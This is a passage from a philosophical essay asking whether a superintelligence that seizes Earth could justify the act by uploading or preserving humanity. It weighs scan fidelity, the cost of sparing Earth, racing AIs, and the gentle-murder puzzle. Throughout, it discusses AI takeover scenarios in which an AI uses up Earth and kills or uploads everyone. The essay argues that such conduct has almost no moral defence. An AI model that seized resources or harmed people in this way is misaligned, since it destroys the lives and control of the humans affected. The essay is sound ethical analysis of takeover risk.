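The expected share saved is *s* × *f* × *r* × *v*. The inputs below are invented, though the cautious value of *s* is close to the share of philosophers who answered "survival", and the cautious value of *f* is close to the neuroscientists' median estimate for decoding memories.

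| | Cautious inputs | Hopeful inputs |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| *f* | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| *r* | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| *v* | 1 | 1 |
| Expected share saved | 6% | 81% |
| Remaining harm among 8.2 billion people | Equivalent to 7.7 billion deaths | Equivalent to 1.5 billion deaths |

A death here means the loss of an average remaining life. Even with the optimistic inputs, the remaining harm equals roughly twenty times the death toll of the Second World War.

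Because the inputs multiply, one low number makes the result low. *AI 2027* ends with the scans still in storage, and if the machine had only a one-in-ten chance of ever running them, the hopeful case would save less than 9% instead of 81%.

The machine controls *r* and can greatly influence *f* and *v*, but it can't make the survival view true. If it scanned everyone perfectly, ran every scan and gave each upload a life as good as the one it replaced, the expected harm would still be 1 − *s* of the total. That is equivalent to 5.7 billion deaths with the cautious value of *s* and 820 million with the hopeful one.

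A scan could fall somewhere between faithful and useless. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Eric Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident and returns from a backup made five months earlier. Losing those months is sad but nothing like an ordinary death. If her last backup dated from when she was five, the loss would be much more like one. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg speaks of "partial deaths" that don't seem as bad. So *f* could stand for the average share of a person that the scans save. But a scan that kept 40% of a woman's memories and habits wouldn't necessarily save 40% of her, since the result might just be somebody who resembled her.

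A defender of preservation could raise the expected share saved by assuming a higher *v*. If uploads lived twenty equally good years for every year they had lost, the expected share saved would be 120% even with the cautious inputs, so people would gain on average. Each person would still have only a 6% chance of waking up. Agar would doubt that the longer life is worth twenty times as much, but even if it is, most people would want to decide for themselves whether to take the bet.

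### One gamble for everyone

The survival view is true for everybody or for nobody, so *s* is a single risk that everyone shares. An expected 1.5 billion deaths therefore does not mean that most people would survive and a minority would die.

If *s* is 0.9 and everything else goes perfectly, there is a 90% chance that uploading kills nobody and a 10% chance that it kills everyone. The expected number of deaths is about 820 million, the same as if all 8.2 billion people had an operation with an independent 10% chance of killing each patient. With the operation, though, the actual number of deaths would almost certainly be within 150,000 of that figure.

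With the other hopeful inputs, the remaining harm is equivalent to about 800 million deaths if the survival view is true and 8.2 billion if it is false. The 1.5 billion figure is their probability-weighted average. With the cautious inputs, the two figures are 6.6 billion and 8.2 billion. The other risks would probably also be shared by everyone. A machine using one scanning method may get nearly every scan right or nearly every one wrong, and it may decide to run everybody or nobody.

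A shared 10% risk of death is no greater for any one person than a separate one, but it is arguably worse for humanity. After the operation, seven billion survivors could raise the orphans and remember the dead, but if the shared gamble failed, no one who had lived before it would be left. The hospital could also stop if it noticed deaths among its first hundred patients. Uploading a hundred people first would show whether the scans worked but not whether anyone had survived, because the uploads would say they had survived either way.

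If Hayworth is right that people can choose which self is the true one, uploading might count as survival for some and not for others. A follower of Parfit might use *s* for the fraction of what matters that uploading preserves, which would turn the gamble into a partial loss for everyone. If Weber is right, slow replacement would improve everybody's chances, but it wouldn't produce an archive.

### Uploads who would be better off dead

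The deprivation account also implies that death can be good for someone. In a second version of Hilda's story, most of the years she would have had after 25 would have been miserable, so dying is better for her than living on. An upload could likewise have a life so bad that the person would have been better off if nobody had run the scan, which would make *v* negative.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that somebody could imprison, mistreat, manipulate, copy or murder digital minds inside a computer without anyone outside seeing it. If *v* is −1, life as an upload is as bad as the lost life would have been good. The total harm is then equivalent to 14.9 billion deaths with the other hopeful inputs, and 8.7 billion with the cautious ones. In this case, more accurate scans and a better chance of survival increase the harm, because both make it more likely that the people who suffer are the ones who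 used to live on Earth.

*v* can also fall below −1. Bostrom and Shulman think that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so someone running on a fast enough computer could experience a thousand years of misery in one year. A small chance of this can outweigh a large chance of a good life. If 95% of uploads had lives as good as the ones they lost, and the other 5% had lives with a *v* of −20, the average would be −0.05, so preservation would be slightly worse on average than letting everyone die.

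Copying people against their will doesn't necessarily make their lives bad. A woman might hate that a hundred versions of her are at work somewhere and still be glad to be alive. But Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, so copying would multiply any mistreatment. On the copy view, the calculation leaves out this mistreatment because it counts only harm to people who were alive before the takeover. The mistreatment would still be terrible for the uploads.

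On the survival view, a scan faithful enough to bring someone back also allows whoever holds it to harm that person. Bostrom and Shulman point out that when software can be a person, pirating it can amount to kidnapping. A machine that cared about the people in its archive would do better to delete their files than to let them fall to someone it expected to torment those people.

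## Whether leaving Earth alone would cost too much

Even if a superintelligence scans everyone perfectly and the survival view is true, taking Earth still has to pass the necessity test. A machine that can reach other galaxies could build nearly everything it plans to without Earth, so the extra good it gets from also taking Earth has to justify the harm on its own.

This changes the result of the earlier example, which set a good of 10²⁰ units against eight billion deaths. In that example, the takeover was proportionate whether or not the machine uploaded anyone, even with each unit of harm weighted 1,000 times. But if leaving Earth alone would give up only a billionth of the good, taking Earth gains 10¹¹ units, which is less than the weighted harm even if the machine uploads everyone. The argument then depends on whether a billionth is about right, and on whether a billionth of something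 so vast is small.

### Bostrom's galaxy-sized reserve

*Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, quotes passages from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom considers telling an AI to do whatever is morally right and letting it work out what that is. The AI might decide that an act is permissible only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then turn everything it can reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and everyone would probably die. Such an AI would also have no reason to upload or archive people, because simulating existing human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

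Bostrom suggests letting the AI have everything except a reserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. The AI would still have a hundred billion galaxies to fill with pleasure. Bostrom is inclined to prefer this, although he admits that it means not always putting moral permissibility first. The reserve would produce less pleasure than filling the Milky Way too, so it is wrong on the theory his AI has adopted. A strict utilitarian AI could therefore say that the reserve doesn't achieve the same good, so the necessity test doesn't require it.

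### Where the billionth comes from

People could also survive on much less than a galaxy. In his 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay and the discussion below it distinguish three ways of keeping people, which would take different amounts of resources.

| What the AI does | Likely delay to its expansion | Likely share of its eventual resources |
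|---|---|---|
| Leaves Earth habitable | Under three years, probably under one | Probably under a billionth |
| Moves people into shelters and uses up Earth | Under a year, probably under a month | Less than leaving Earth habitable |
| Keeps people only as uploads | However long it takes to gather and scan everyone | Perhaps a trillionth |

Leaving Earth alone would mainly delay a superintelligence, and the sunlight it gave up would be almost negligible by comparison. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives Earth's share of the Sun's light as one part in 2.2 billion. That resembles Christiano's figure but measures something else, because it counts only the light of the Sun, one of perhaps 10²² stars in a hundred billion galaxies.

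Leaving a gap for the light would take some engineering. Solar collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so a gap wouldn't stay in line with Earth by itself. Heat from the collectors could also overheat the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. The AI could solve the first problem by leaving a whole ring empty, which would keep Earth in sunlight all year. The ring would let through roughly one part in 23,500 of one star's light.

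Delay matters because the universe is expanding, and the AI can never reach galaxies it sets out for too late. The AI would start on Earth, where it could boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn rock into probes. Suppose that its industry doubles every month, and that starting on the Moon instead would leave it with a thousandth of the industry. It would need about ten doublings to make up the difference, which would delay it by ten months. In general, starting with 1/*k* of the industry causes a delay of *T* log₂ *k*, where *T* is the doubling time. If the resources within reach shrank steadily to nothing over ten billion years, a ten-month delay would lose the AI about one part in 12 billion of them.

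Those inputs are invented, and nobody seems to have worked out the real ones in detail. Christiano offered his figure as a guess, and Greenblatt calls the essay's notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Greenblatt had also joined the 2023 discussion, so their rough agreement is weak evidence. But the loss would still be small even if the estimate were far off. If industry doubled every year instead of every month, the AI in the example would be delayed ten years and lose a billionth.

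An AI may not have to give up much more to keep people alive than to upload them. Answering a reader, Greenblatt guessed that it would give up one to a thousand times as much to keep physical humans alive. In both cases, most of the loss comes from the delay while the AI reaches everyone. If Weber is right that people survive uploading only when the replacement is slow, a 100-day replacement for each person could take longer than moving everyone into shelters.

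The shelters would need little material. One of Greenblatt's commenters, who argued that keeping biological humans would take too many resources, allowed each person 100 times their own weight in supporting matter. For eight billion people weighing 80 kg each, that is 64 billion tonnes, or about one part in a hundred billion of Earth's mass. People in shelters would lose their homes but keep their bodies, and nobody would need to settle whether an upload is the same person. So even a machine that had to take Earth apart could probably avoid destructive scanning.

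### A small share of an astronomical good

Häggström thinks Bostrom's appeal to fractions is a mistake. The choice between the reserve and an all-hedonium universe affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant. Choosing the reserve might mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström asks whether that wouldn't be far more immoral than anything anyone has done on Earth, and compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve and doesn't know what he would do, but he objects to Bostrom calling this preference consistent with placing great weight on morality.

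The objection also applies to leaving one planet alone. If sparing Earth meant giving up even a billionth of a hundred billion galaxies, that would be a hundred galaxies. At 10⁴⁵ beings per galaxy, it would prevent 10⁴⁷ happy lives, or about 10³⁷ for every person now alive. Those lives would still outweigh the harm to people now alive if harm counted 1,000 times as much as good.

If good adds up across possible lives, Häggström is right and the fraction doesn't matter. But then preservation also takes too many resources, since a trillionth of the total is 10⁴⁴ lives. An AI that still runs eight billion uploads must care about something else, such as what people are owed, and it needs a reason for not caring enough to leave them alone. It could value people at more than a trillionth of its resources but less than a billionth. That position is consistent but oddly convenient, and it would fail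 if uploading people took about as many resources as keeping them alive.

Measuring Earth as a fraction of all available resources makes more sense when an AI is dividing them between parties, or between moral theories it can't choose between. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* quotes Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that a superintelligence might share resources with humanity "to hedge against moral error". An AI unsure whether to maximise happiness or respect rights could devote nearly everything to happiness and still spare Earth, which would achieve almost all of what each theory recommends.

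Häggström could answer that this is the wrong way to handle uncertainty. If the AI multiplies what is at stake on each theory by the chance that the theory is true, even a 1% chance that only totals matter puts 10⁴⁵ expected lives against eight billion people. The compromise works only if the AI instead looks for a settlement between the theories, as if they were parties to a negotiation. Philosophers haven't agreed on which method is right. But an AI that simply multiplied would follow whichever theory involved the largest numbers, however unlikely it was, and that seems a poor way to decide to do something irreversible to people who object.

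The minds that lose out if Earth is spared could also have claims to its resources, if they existed. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. In one example, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so each human uses as much energy as 120 digital minds. They point out that such minds might have a stronger claim than humans to scarce resources even on views that aren't utilitarian. But a machine choosing whether to take Earth hasn't created them yet. If it first created a trillion digital minds and then argued that they would die without Earth's energy, it would be responsible for the shortage.

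### An AI with no reason to pay

Soares and Yudkowsky accept that sparing Earth would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, but deny that this makes it likely. They point out in their supplement that you could also easily keep forty-one stones in your house, and you almost certainly don't. Eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, which is trivial for an AI that can harvest stars. The AI would still not spare that power unless it preferred the result to everything else it could do with it.

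In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of the Sun's output to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. People couldn't count on buying the sunlight either. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, a country can gain from trading with one that is worse at producing everything, but this assumes that both will go on existing. When cars arrived, horses were sent to the glue factory because their work no longer paid for their hay.

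A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another posting of Yudkowsky's essay, thought the comparison with Arnault was unfair, because people are asking to keep something they already have. In the commenter's version, you founded a company making $77 a year, Arnault seized it and built it into one making $170 billion, and you ask him for $77 a year so that you don't starve. Most people would probably expect him to agree. Yudkowsky's narrower point still holds, because Arnault would agree out of decency, and a large fortune doesn't make him decent.

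These arguments are about what an AI would do, and they don't excuse it. If Arnault let you starve to save $77, he couldn't claim that it was necessary. The less an AI would lose by sparing Earth, the worse it would be to refuse, so the AI in Soares and Yudkowsky's grim forecast would have almost no moral defence.

Greenblatt disagrees with them about how likely an AI is to care. A reader of the Redwood Research essay objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a slight share of your resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than devoting 1% of the pantry to apples. Likewise, an AI that slightly prefers having humans around will still take a galaxy if sparing Earth means giving one up. Greenblatt replied that some agents do spend a small share of their resources on such preferences however rich they become,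 and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. This is the same dispute as Häggström's, but about psychology. Greenblatt later estimated about a 35% chance that an AI would intrinsically care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion of its resources on keeping humans alive.

An AI could also care in the wrong way. Soares wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses are still around because some people like them, but that getting an AI to like us that way is a big unsolved problem. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, he and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that wants people to get what they want but can't spare much matter for them. It digitises everyone's brains, puts them in a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first people to master the environment become its permanent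 dictators, on a clump of computers floating in space. They offer this as an illustration, not a prediction, but it is a plausible picture of what might happen to people if an AI set aside very few resources for them.

*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* gives selfish reasons for an AI to keep people. An AI that might one day meet powerful aliens has reason to show that it can be trusted with weaker creatures, and killing its creators would be irreversible. An archive might serve this purpose nearly as well. One of Greenblatt's commenters argued that stored people would appeal to a wider range of buyers, including the merely curious, and that the AI could rebuild the solar system for a buyer who wanted it. Greenblatt thought the highest bidder was unlikely to want something that most humans would regard as about as bad as death. Aliens who cared about people's wishes would presumably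 pay more for people the AI had left alone.

### Impatience and competition

Greenblatt's low figures rest on the assumption that the AI is patient and has no rivals. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each month it had to wait, that monthly loss would be ten million times larger than a billionth, and the AI might well kill everyone to avoid the delay. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI is also less likely to take over, because a slow takeover would be worth less to it and it would be more willing to make a deal.

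Most utilitarians think that pleasure next month matters as much as pleasure today, so an AI acting for the total good couldn't justify taking Earth just because it disliked waiting. It would have a good reason to hurry if people were dying of diseases it could cure, but it could cure them without taking their planet.

Competition would give an AI a stronger reason not to delay. If two AIs are racing to claim the stars and one stops for a month to protect people, the other might take nearly everything. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. He also noted that going a few days faster mainly changes who gets the resources and doesn't give society as a whole more of them in the long run.

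So whether the race excuses the faster AI depends on what its rival would do with the stars. If the rival would fill them with misery, winning might matter enough to justify some harm to people on Earth. If the rival would create just as much happiness, an AI that cared only about total happiness would have no reason to mind losing, so the race wouldn't justify killing eight billion people.

The racing AIs might also agree to spare Earth. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that AIs could inspect each other's minds or jointly build a third AI that both trust. The essay replies that this may be harder than it sounds, because an AI could expose its weaknesses by letting another AI inspect its mind. In *AI 2027*, however, the two rivals do agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which later kills everyone, so the race between them can't be its reason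 for doing so.

### A machine too young to scan everyone

An AI has the strongest reason to use up Earth just after it takes over, when it has few other resources. That is also when it is least able to scan eight billion brains. By the time it could scan them, it would probably have factories in space, and Earth makes up only about one part in 450 of the mass of the solar system's planets. An AI that intends to upload everyone would therefore have to keep them alive through the period when Earth is most useful to it. After that, lack of time would be a weak reason not to spare them.

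A superintelligence could try to avoid waiting for scanning technology by freezing people or preserving their brains with chemicals, and scanning them later. That would probably take fewer resources than housing them. But the superintelligence would have to stop eight billion brains before it had learned to read one, and if the method failed to preserve the structures that hold memories, it would find out too late. It would still have to reach everybody, which accounts for much of the delay that comes with sparing them.

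An AI that is still weak might instead argue that humans are too dangerous to leave alone. Christiano thought that such an AI might have trouble making sure humans weren't a threat without killing them, and people would certainly fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil. But the AI couldn't claim self-defence, because people would be defending themselves against its aggression. The danger would also fade as the AI grew stronger. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an AI with a large enough advantage over humanity could keep humanity alive using few resources, even allowing for any danger people might pose later.

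### Gentle murder

If a machine is going to take Earth anyway, it seems obvious that it ought to preserve people first, at least those who would want it to. It is tempting to infer that a machine that preserves everyone is doing what it ought to do. In 1984, the philosopher James Forrester published a puzzle that shows what is wrong with this inference. It begins with three claims that can all be true:

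1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.

The second and third claims seem to imply that Smith ought to murder Jones gently. Murdering gently entails murdering. Under standard deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, if you ought to do one thing and doing it entails doing another, you ought to do the other too. By that rule, Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first claim.

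Some philosophers respond by giving up the rule. Others say that the duty to be gentle is conditional, and that Smith doesn't turn it into an unconditional duty by deciding to commit the murder. On a common version of this second approach, we rank the available options and say that someone ought to do *B*, given *A*, if the best options that include *A* also include *B*. The machine's options might rank as follows, from best to worst:

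1. It spares Earth.
2. It takes Earth and preserves people.
3. It takes Earth and preserves nobody.

If the machine takes Earth, it ought to preserve people, because that is better than taking Earth without preserving them. But it ought to spare Earth, because that is the best of the three options. Neither claim implies that the machine ought to take Earth, or even that it may. Kamm's secondary permissibility is different because it applies only if the greater harm was already permissible.

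The condition "given that the machine takes Earth" is also easy to misread. It might mean that the machine can no longer stop, perhaps because it has already let the planet freeze beyond recovery. Preserving people is then the best thing it can still do. But it might mean only that the machine has decided to take Earth, in which case it can still spare Earth, however determined it is not to. Similarly, if a thief is about to drive off in a car with a baby asleep in the back, we can rightly tell him to leave the baby on the doorstep, but he should also leave the car.

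People who expect an AI to take Earth's resources anyway might still reasonably ask it to keep the means to restore the planet. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, asks it to spare the biosphere or, if it is determined not to, at least to make sure it has the technical ability to restore Earth as it was. The second request carries some risk, because the AI might treat it as an acceptable substitute for the first. The letter guards against this by asking first for the biosphere to be spared, and by warning that resurrected humans would find it much harder to trust an AI that had destroyed it.

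The second request also shows a difference between the machine and Smith, who can do nothing more for Jones once Jones is dead. A machine that has kept good scans and a detailed record of Earth might be able to rebuild the people and the planet. On the survival view, this would give people back much of what it took from them. It would owe them this even if it had preserved everyone as gently as possible. By then it might control thousands of stars, so one planet would be an even smaller share of its resources than when it refused to spare Earth.
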